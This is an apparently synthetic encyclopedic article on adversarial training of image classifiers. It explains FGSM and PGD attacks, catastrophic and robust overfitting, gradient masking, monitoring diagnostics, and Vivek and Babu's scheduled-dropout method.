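# Dropout and dropout schedules in adversarial training

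## Dropout, adversarial training and two kinds of overfitting

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has changed very slightly to raise the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The change can be too small to see and still lead the network to a wrong label. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, where the network just memorises its training data. It is relevant to adversarial training because adversarially trained networks overfit badly in circumstances where ordinary networks mostly do not.

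### Training against an attack

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a network's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a single linear unit with n weights of average size m. An attacker who adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one raises the unit's output by εmn. No input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with n, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

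The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unchanged images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on images that a named attack has perturbed within the budget.

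Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The condition under the "max" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. The inner step is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that increases the loss the most while the weights are held fixed. The outer step then holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Training repeats both steps for every batch of images.

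If the inner maximum is small, no perturbation within the budget can do much harm, even one found by an attack that hasn't been invented yet. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses the perturbations that a particular attack finds. If that attack is weak, the network may still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss near x as a straight line, L(x+δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L. Within the budget, that sum is largest when every entry of δ takes the full size ε and the sign of the matching entry of the gradient:

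$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For logistic regression this is the exact answer. For a deep network the loss curves, and a single long step along a straight line can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

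Clipping moves any entry outside the budget back to its edge. The attack starts from zero or from a random point within the budget. PGD-10 takes ten steps, typically of 2/255 when the budget is 8/255. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

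The drawback of PGD is the computation it requires. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per batch, to update the weights. FGSM training needs two, because the attack requires its own gradient with respect to the image. Training with N-step PGD needs N + 1, so PGD-10 needs eleven. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, timed FGSM and PGD training on CIFAR-10 with the same hardware and speed-ups. One epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM. This ratio of about four is what we would expect, since seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations per batch and FGSM needs two. FGSM is the weaker attack, so the time saved is the only reason to use it for training.

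### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout in its simplest form, which omits a random half of the network's hidden units for each training case. This was meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. Such combinations may fit only the training data. When the other units are often missing, a unit has to be useful more generally. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the procedure as training an exponential number of "thinned" networks at once. A network with n units has 2ⁿ thinned versions, one for each choice of which units to keep, and they all share one set of weights.

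In current software, a dropout layer replaces each incoming value h by

$$\tilde h = \frac{r}{1-p}\,h, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The number p is the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is set to zero. The particular set of zeros and ones is the dropout mask, and the layer draws a new mask on every forward pass. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the expected value of the output at h. The remaining values double at p = 0.5 and grow by a quarter at p = 0.2. Because this scaling happens during training, the layer passes its input through unchanged at test time, according to the documentation for *Dropout* in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. The 2012 paper instead left the training values unscaled and halved the outgoing weights at test time.

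The rescaling preserves the average but does not remove the noise. For a given h, the output has variance h²p/(1 − p), which is h² at p = 0.5 and h²/9 at p = 0.1. The dropout rate therefore controls the amount of noise in training, and at p = 0 the layer has no effect.

Dropping single units works poorly in convolutional layers, which do most of the computation in image networks. Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a grid recording how strongly one filter responded at each place in the image. Neighbouring places tend to give nearly the same response. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, tried unit dropout on feature maps and found that it generally lengthened training without preventing overfitting. They explained that when one position is set to zero, its neighbour still has almost the same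 value and gradient. The filter therefore receives much the same update, only smaller, so dropout acts like a lower learning rate.

Channel dropout makes one random draw per feature map and zeroes the whole map or none of it. It is also called dropout-2D, after PyTorch's *Dropout2d*. For a layer with 16 maps of 32 by 32 positions, channel dropout makes 16 draws per image, compared with 16,384 for unit dropout.

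### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

Overfitting ordinarily means doing well on the training data and worse on new data. In adversarial training, a network can also overfit to the attack. Catastrophic overfitting is overfitting to a weak training attack. The network resists that attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones, even on the training images. Robust overfitting is overfitting to the training set. The network keeps getting better at resisting the attack on training images while getting worse at resisting the same attack on test images.

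Catastrophic overfitting happens suddenly, mostly in single-step training. Wong and colleagues, who named it, saw accuracy against PGD fall to zero within a couple of epochs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. A rerun that saved the network every 25 batches showed that the fall happened within 75 batches. The network stayed robust to FGSM throughout, so someone monitoring only the training attack would not have noticed the failure.

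Wong and colleagues suggest that this happens because FGSM's perturbations lack variety. Starting from an unchanged image, FGSM moves each value up or down by exactly ε or leaves it alone, so the network never trains on anything in between. When they ran PGD against collapsed networks, its perturbations tended to lie between these values, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Pan asks instead why training does not repair the damage. Along the path in weight space from a robust network to a collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level while robustness against PGD-10 fell by about 70% or more. A loss that flat does very little to push training back toward the robust network.

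Robust overfitting develops more slowly and is the usual problem in multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 was lowest shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then rose from 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the rise began before any learning-rate cut. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports much milder robust overfitting at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets.

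In robust overfitting, the network loses its margin of safety. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the best and last checkpoints of a PGD-trained network and found that about 10% of test images withstood a 20-step PGD attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The network could still classify the clean versions of these images. The paper's interpretation, which seems plausible, is that fitting noise in the training set had bent the decision boundary too close to them.

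A stronger attack on a single batch of training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, the network still developed the slower robust overfitting. The two failures also do not divide strictly by training method. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more prevalent in single-step training, but does not say it occurs only there.

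### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient no longer guides them effectively. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term for a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it geometrically as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who takes more steps or uses another method can find them.

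Some defences mask their gradients by design, for instance by adding an operation that has no derivative. FGSM training can produce the same masking without being designed to. Pan measured the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD-10's direction, where 1 means that they agree and 0 that they are unrelated. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 across the collapse. Afterwards, robust accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD, although PGD-10 could break the same network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, FGSM perturbations already lowered the loss on a few training images. Once this happens for most images, FGSM training mostly stops giving the network adversarial examples.

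A figure for robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack behind it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on masked gradients; they broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. PGD adversarial training was among the two that did not. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that researchers would have a standard test with no settings to tune. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail:

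- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with a step size that starts large and halves whenever progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that depends only on the relative spacing of the network's scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a network is almost certain of its answer, and this loss avoids the problem.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
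- Square Attack, which tries out changes and observes the network's output. It uses no gradients, so masking them is no protection.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them it found robust accuracy more than ten points lower than the original papers reported. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that passing it proves a network robust.

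### Dropout with a falling rate

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, trace gradient masking in FGSM training to overfitting in its early stages. The network overfits to the FGSM examples, after which FGSM can no longer produce useful ones. Their remedy, SADS, keeps the single-step attack and adds dropout after every non-linear layer, with channel dropout after convolutional layers and unit dropout after fully connected ones. The dropout rate starts high, when they believe the overfitting begins, and falls linearly to zero during training, because a rate that stays high leaves the network underfitted.

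There was some reason to doubt that this would work, because Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that dropout does not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Vivek and Babu accept that finding for dropout as it is usually used, at a fixed rate and only after the fully connected layers, so their case depends on where the dropout layers are placed and how the rate changes.

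## Diagnosing overfitting during robust training

The case for SADS depends on Vivek and Babu's diagnosis of early overfitting. The usual check for overfitting, which compares the training loss with the loss on held-out images, can miss it. An attack that has stopped working produces harmless images from both sets, so both losses stay low. Monitoring robust training therefore requires checking whether the attack still works, as well as how the network performs.

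### The loss ratio

Vivek and Babu check the attack by dividing the loss on adversarial examples by the loss on the clean images they came from:

$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{\text{loss on adversarial examples}}{\text{loss on the matching clean examples}}$$

A value above 1 means the perturbations raise the loss, as an attack should, while a value below 1 means they lower it, making the adversarial images easier for the network than the originals.

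With cross-entropy, the loss on one image is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose q is 0.80 on a clean image and FGSM lowers it to 0.30. The losses are 0.22 and 1.20, so R_ε is about 5.4. If q is later 0.90 on the clean image and FGSM raises it to 0.95, the losses are 0.105 and 0.051, and R_ε is about 0.49. Training still uses this perturbed image as an adversarial example, but the network learns nothing about attacks from it.

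A high ratio is less informative than a low one, because the clean loss in the denominator can become very small. If q is 0.99 on the clean image and 0.95 under attack, R_ε is about 5.1, close to the first example, although the attack has done almost no damage. Plotting the two losses alongside their ratio helps identify such cases.

Vivek and Babu tracked R_ε while training LeNet+, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Under FGSM training, the ratio rose, then fell quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. Under PGD training, it rose and levelled off. With SADS, it never decayed on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

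A ratio below 1 shows that the attack has failed. To show that the network had also overfitted, they measured its loss on adversarial validation images, which they made by running FGSM on a separate, normally trained network. If they had attacked the network they were training, its masked gradient would have weakened the validation images too, and the validation loss could have stayed low. Images made with another network do not depend on that gradient, and they can still fool the network being trained because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The loss on these images began to rise when R_ε began to fall. The same happened with source networks of other architectures and with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

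The trend in this validation loss is more useful than its level, since transferred attacks are fairly weak. The FGSM-trained network that Vivek and Babu tested on CIFAR-10 classified 76% to 87% of transferred images correctly, but PGD using the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 0.09%. Their MNIST curves omit PGD accuracy during training, so they do not show whether robustness vanishes just as R_ε crosses 1.

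### Gradient alignment

FGSM is certain to find the most damaging perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure how nearly a network meets this condition. They compute the gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget around it, then take the cosine of the angle between the two. Gradient alignment is the average of this cosine:

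$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Each entry of η is a uniform random number between −ε and ε. An alignment of 1 means the loss is locally linear, and an alignment near 0 means the gradient at the image does not predict the gradient a short distance away.

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy on the test set fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within an epoch, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the angle between the gradients grew from about 18 degrees to about 87. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so for 20 epochs FGSM had been nearly as effective an attack as PGD, which takes more compute.

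A slow decline in alignment does not by itself indicate catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decrease gradually without it on ImageNet at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for perturbations that FGSM misses. They took images that the network classified correctly with and without a full-size FGSM perturbation, then tested 100 smaller multiples of that perturbation on each image. They defined distortion as the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of the smaller sizes. Distortion stayed at zero throughout multi-step training, but in single-step training it rose when robustness collapsed, which means that the network could classify an image correctly under a perturbation of size ε and still misclassify it under a weaker version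 of the same perturbation.

Their run also shows why a single measurement is not enough. The network lost its robustness to seven-step PGD at epoch 22, recovered it around epoch 45, and lost it for good after epoch 72.

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure of FGSM training to the fixed size of its perturbations, not their direction. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They ran PGD training but pushed every entry of each perturbation out to +ε or −ε before the network trained on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM. Training only on full-size perturbations therefore works if their signs are computed over several gradient steps. The result also counts against the suggestion by Wong and colleagues that FGSM training fails because its perturbations lack variety.

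### The collapse at batch resolution

Measuring accuracy once per epoch is too infrequent to show how a collapse in robust accuracy develops. Pan trained ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse occurred between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. In the 100 batches that contained the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

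The rise in clean accuracy makes sense because a network that trains on harmless perturbations is in effect training on clean images. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with a randomly started FGSM at a budget of 16/255. Clean accuracy rose from 54.7% at the most robust checkpoint to 80.8% at the end of training, when PGD-10 accuracy was zero. A sudden improvement on clean images during single-step training is therefore a reason to run a stronger attack immediately.

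Pan found an early warning in the cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction, which declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. An epoch of CIFAR-10 contains about 390 batches of 128 images, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss this decline. Statistical warning signs computed from epoch-level curves gave an alarm in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no more reliable as a warning, since healthy runs sometimes had gaps of 15 points.

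The images also lost robustness at different times. About 16% of the validation images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images that the network had classified correctly by only a small margin. In a second training run, images failed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

The choice of attack matters as much as the timing. Three-step PGD completely missed the collapse Pan reported. Ten-step PGD reveals most collapses but can overstate the remaining robustness. One collapsed network tested by Zhao and colleagues had 11.4% accuracy against PGD-10, 3.7% against PGD-50 and 0.08% against AutoAttack.

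For labelling finished runs, Pan counts a collapse when three things happen on validation images:

- PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- It stays below 10% for the next three epochs.
- FGSM accuracy remains above 30% meanwhile.

To catch a collapse during training, Pan resets the weights to their running average when PGD-10 accuracy falls 8 points below its best value so far. Over 600 epochs of healthy training with Pan's own method, accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best value up to that point, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Other training methods may fluctuate more and would need their own threshold.

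Validation accuracy can still mislead. One of Pan's runs kept 59% PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images and a healthy cosine of 0.85, but had only 25.6% PGD-50 accuracy on the test set. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. This explanation is puzzling because the network never trained on those images, and the two accuracies also come from attacks of different strength. However, the run's clean test accuracy was unusually high, at 92.6% compared with about 80% for healthy runs of the same method.

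### Weight drift

The update rule shows why Pan thinks a flat training loss lets the weights drift. A gradient step with learning rate λ changes the weights by −λ∇L. The part of that step along a given direction v in weight space is

$$-\lambda\,\langle \nabla_\theta L,\ v\rangle$$

This is close to zero when the training loss is nearly flat along v, however steeply robustness falls in the same direction.

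To look for such a direction, Pan used the running average of the weights, which lags behind the current weights and kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights and recomputed the training attack at each point. Robustness fell sharply about 60% to 80% of the way along. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the average, so the optimiser had not found a better solution to the training objective.

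A flat loss better explains why a collapse persists than why it starts. Pan treats the drift as random noise in training, but also reports that in plain FGSM training, which these measurements cover, the drift has a persistent bias that eventually pulls the average along with it. Something must be pushing the weights in that direction, and a flat loss does not explain what. The temporary recovery in the run by Kim and colleagues further complicates the explanation, although noise could carry the weights back as well as away.

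### Robust overfitting on held-out images

Robust overfitting shows up as a widening gap between robust accuracy on training images and on held-out images under the same attack. The other measurements are not designed to detect it. When it occurs, the training attack still works on the training images, and R_ε should stay above 1.

In the CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, robust training error kept falling while robust test error rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. The size of this increase varies by dataset. Robust test error rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to about 85.5% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. So although Vivek and Babu saw R_ε level off during PGD training on MNIST, this does not guarantee that PGD training avoids overfitting on harder data.

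The start of overfitting is easiest to spot when the learning rate drops abruptly. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother schedules, which produced smoother curves but the same overfitting, and the best result was worse than with abrupt drops.

Clean accuracy does not help diagnose robust overfitting. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10. Between the best and the final checkpoint, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly from 83.8% to 84.8%. Both this study and the one by Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test set, which slightly inflates that score. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this bias.

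### Whether the networks are memorising

Researchers often call these failures memorisation, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Dong and colleagues use the word in two senses. The first is the ability to fit labels that contain no information. They gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label and trained on adversarial examples. PGD training failed to fit these labels, but TRADES, a multi-step method that adds a penalty for differences between clean and adversarial predictions, fitted nearly all of them. The network therefore had enough capacity, and they attribute PGD training's failure to unstable gradients. When they mixed in the loss on clean images early in training, PGD training fitted the random labels too.

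Their second sense concerns real labels, and they use it to explain robust overfitting. A standard training label gives the correct class a probability of 1. But some images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that no network should be certain about them after the worst perturbation within the budget. A fully confident label for these images is effectively noise, and the network fits that noise late in training.

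Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for their explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur in their runs at small perturbation budgets, where confident labels are more reasonable. Two independently trained networks also largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the images. Penalizing overconfident predictions cut the drop in PGD-10 accuracy from 7.7 points to about 1, which further supports the explanation.

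They trained TRADES with various combinations of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and none made much difference to the network's ability to memorise adversarial examples. This gives little reason to expect dropout to cure robust overfitting. The result matters less for SADS, whose purpose is to keep the FGSM attack working.

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, propose a broader meaning of over-memorisation that also covers ordinary overfitting. They use the term for a network suddenly becoming highly confident about certain training examples and staying confident after they are removed from training. In ordinary training, the loss on such examples rose by only about 0.01 after their removal. In both single-step and multi-step adversarial training, confidence surged in a similar way as overfitting began,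 and removing the high-confidence examples reduced the overfitting. About 90% of the most confidently classified adversarial examples came from the most confidently classified clean images, so the clean training loss is enough to find them.

"Memorisation" describes robust overfitting well, because the network fits particular training images and becomes less robust on new ones. It describes catastrophic overfitting much less well. In the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM accuracy doubled on the test set, which memorising individual training images would not cause. The network had learned something about FGSM that carried over to new images. This may explain the surge of confidence that Lin and colleagues observed, since FGSM examples become easy once the attack stops working. Removing the easiest examples could then help because it removes those on which the attack has already failed.

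There is also direct evidence that the two failures are separate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented catastrophic overfitting in runs of up to 200 epochs by penalizing poor gradient alignment, but training beyond 30 epochs still made robustness on the test set slightly worse.

### Shared features and backdoor-like pathways

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* concerns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps to distinguish a truck from a bird, but it also raises the score for "car". Once the training loss is low, the easiest way for the network to reduce it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features unique to one class. The paper argues that this discards information useful against attacks.

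To measure this, the paper calculates how much each internal feature adds to the correct class's score on adversarial test images and averages the results by class. It then takes the cosine similarity between each pair of classes and sums the positive values. The highest possible total with ten classes is 90. For a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, the total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the total dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

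The explanation is more convincing for robust overfitting, where it fits the evidence on overconfident labels, than for catastrophic overfitting. In a simplified linear model, the paper proves that training discards shared features entirely once the budget passes a threshold. For catastrophic overfitting, the main evidence is that the score and robustness fell together. The score is computed from adversarial images that the collapsed network already misclassifies, so the collapse could have caused the low value.

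Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network by adding a trigger pattern to some training images. A closer comparison is "unlearnable" data, where every training image carries a small perturbation that is easier to learn than the picture itself. On this account, a network trained with FGSM develops a separate pathway that detects the perturbation and predicts the label from it.

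After one collapse on CIFAR-100, the network classified 39.4% of clean images correctly, 47.4% of FGSM images and none of the PGD-10 images. The FGSM perturbations made images easier to classify, so they were behaving like clues to the label, which an R_ε below 1 also suggests. Zhao and colleagues prevented collapse by penalising the part of the perturbation common to all images of a class, which raised the final PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 34.0%. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average for their layer, and that suppressing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs.

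These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but many different penalties prevent catastrophic overfitting, so the success of one does not establish what causes it. A label clue should also differ from class to class, yet in the collapsed networks the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation, which is possible but weakens the analogy with a backdoor. The weight-drift account is compatible with theirs because it describes how training fails to reverse the change, not what the network has learned.

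### A monitoring routine

The explanations remain unsettled, but monitoring does not depend on them. It makes sense to record clean, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images once per epoch, along with PGD-10 accuracy on a sample of training images. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images takes 10,000 per-image gradient computations. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes 98,000, so the held-out check adds about 10%, compared with less than 2% in PGD-10 training.

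Single-step training also needs a check within the epoch, about every 50 batches. R_ε takes little extra compute because FGSM training already produces the adversarial examples. Gradient alignment needs one more gradient per batch, since FGSM has already computed the gradient at the clean images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that alignment fell together with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, so it is a reasonable substitute that takes less compute, although Pan measured the early warning with the FGSM-PGD cosine. Saved checkpoints need to be tested with PGD-50 or AutoAttack before anyone relies on them.

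| Symptom | Measurement | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM examples have a lower loss than the clean images | R_ε below 1 on training batches, about every 50 batches | The training attack has stopped working; run PGD-10 at once |
| R_ε falls while loss rises on adversarial images from a separate network | Loss on a fixed validation set, every epoch | Overfitting to the training attack |
| The input gradient changes direction sharply within the budget | Gradient alignment, or the cosine between FGSM and PGD directions, about every 50 batches | Catastrophic overfitting is close or under way |
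| Gradient alignment declines slowly and PGD-10 accuracy holds | The same measurements over several epochs | No sign of catastrophic overfitting |
| PGD-10 accuracy drops towards zero while FGSM and clean accuracy jump | All three accuracies on held-out images, every epoch | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Accuracy is high against FGSM or three-step PGD and very low against stronger attacks | PGD-50 or AutoAttack on saved checkpoints | Gradient masking |
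| PGD-10 accuracy rises on training images and slowly falls on held-out ones | PGD-10 on both sets, every epoch | Robust overfitting |

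## Placing dropout after every non-linear layer

An image network usually starts with convolutional layers, which extract features, and ends with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Each layer except the last normally ends with a non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. SADS adds dropout after each of these functions, whereas networks traditionally have it only after the fully connected layers. Vivek and Babu report that single-step adversarial training needs this wider placement to produce a robust network.

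### The two placements on LeNet+

LeNet+ is small enough to show both placements in full, using the layers that Vivek and Babu list. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block of a feature map, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities.

| Layer of LeNet+ | Traditional placement | Placement in SADS |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with 32 filters of 5 by 5, then ReLU | No dropout | Channel dropout |
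| Max pooling | No dropout | No dropout |
| Convolution with 64 filters of 5 by 5, then ReLU | No dropout | Channel dropout |
| Max pooling | No dropout | No dropout |
| Fully connected layer of 1,024 units, then ReLU | Unit dropout | Unit dropout |
| Fully connected output layer, then softmax | No dropout | No dropout |

Placing dropout after every non-linear layer adds only 96 random draws per image, one for each feature map, to the 1,024 draws for the fully connected units. But each of those 96 draws can zero a filter's entire output for the image.

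Traditionally, dropout is placed only in the fully connected layers, which makes sense if overfitting happens where most of the weights are. In LeNet+, which takes MNIST's 28-by-28 images, the two convolutional layers have about 52,000 weights, while the fully connected layers have more than a million. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) considered this argument but found that dropout in the convolutional layers also helped. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, test error was 14.32% with dropout in only the fully connected layers and 12.61% with dropout in every layer. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 41.26% to 37.20%. They attribute the improvement to dropout in the lower layers giving the fully connected layers noisy inputs, which are harder to overfit. These errors are on clean images, so they show only that convolutional dropout can reduce ordinary overfitting.

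### The placement experiment

Vivek and Babu trained LeNet+ on MNIST with FGSM at a budget of 0.3, trying each placement at a range of fixed dropout rates. They then attacked the trained networks using 40-step PGD with a step size of 0.01. Their FGSM-trained baseline, which did not use their method, classified 99.34% of clean test images and 89.04% of FGSM images correctly, but only 0.17% of PGD images.

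Dropout after all three non-linear layers gave a much larger gain in PGD accuracy than dropout after the fully connected layer alone. With dropout after all three, robustness was highest at p = 0.4, and both clean and PGD accuracy fell at higher rates. Vivek and Babu plot these results without giving exact accuracies, so it is hard to say precisely how much the two placements differ.

They also trained LeNet+ on clean images with each placement, as a control. Neither placement made these networks significantly more robust. So dropout does not produce robustness by itself, and its effect in FGSM training depends on the adversarial examples.

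The comparison's main weakness is that the two networks differ in the amount of dropout as well as its location. At p = 0.4, a path from the image to the output that runs through one feature map in each convolutional layer and one fully connected unit remains intact under all three masks with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. A single dropout layer would need a rate of about 0.78 to block as many paths. Vivek and Babu varied the rate in both placements, which partly answers the objection. But they did not try dropout after the convolutional layers alone, which would have been the most direct test of whether dropout in those layers matters. They also used channel dropout in one part of the network and unit dropout in the other, so the type of dropout varies with its position.

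Results on MNIST may also overstate the importance of early layers. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that nearly every pixel in its images is either black or white. A first layer that rounded each pixel at 0.5 would therefore undo any change of up to 0.3, but the same rounding would not work on colour photographs.

Later work on catastrophic overfitting gives the method only brief attention. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention that dropout on all layers helps stabilise FGSM training, but group it with other fast methods that reach about the same robustness as FGSM from a random start. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) object that Vivek and Babu tested only small perturbation budgets, and that dropout after every non-linear layer could make the network underfit. Both objections are reasonable, and the second is consistent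 with the decline above p = 0.4.

### The earlier negative results

Vivek and Babu blame the traditional placement for two earlier results in which dropout did not improve robustness. This explanation does not fit the first result, by Goodfellow and colleagues, very well.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with dropout, and it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. A larger network of the same kind, trained partly on adversarial examples, misclassified 17.9%. Both were maxout networks, which use the largest of several linear functions in place of a ReLU. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) describes the original design. The MNIST version has two hidden layers, both fully connected, and applies a dropout mask before every multiplication by weights, so every non-linear layer has dropout.

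The convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 follows the same rule, so its convolutional layers presumably had dropout too. It misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.1 on rescaled images.

These networks were all trained on clean images, so the 2014 result doesn't show whether dropout helps adversarial training. It does agree with Vivek and Babu's control, in which no placement of dropout helped normally trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also used dropout in their adversarially trained maxout network, but they did not train a version without it, and they measured the network's robustness with single-step attacks.

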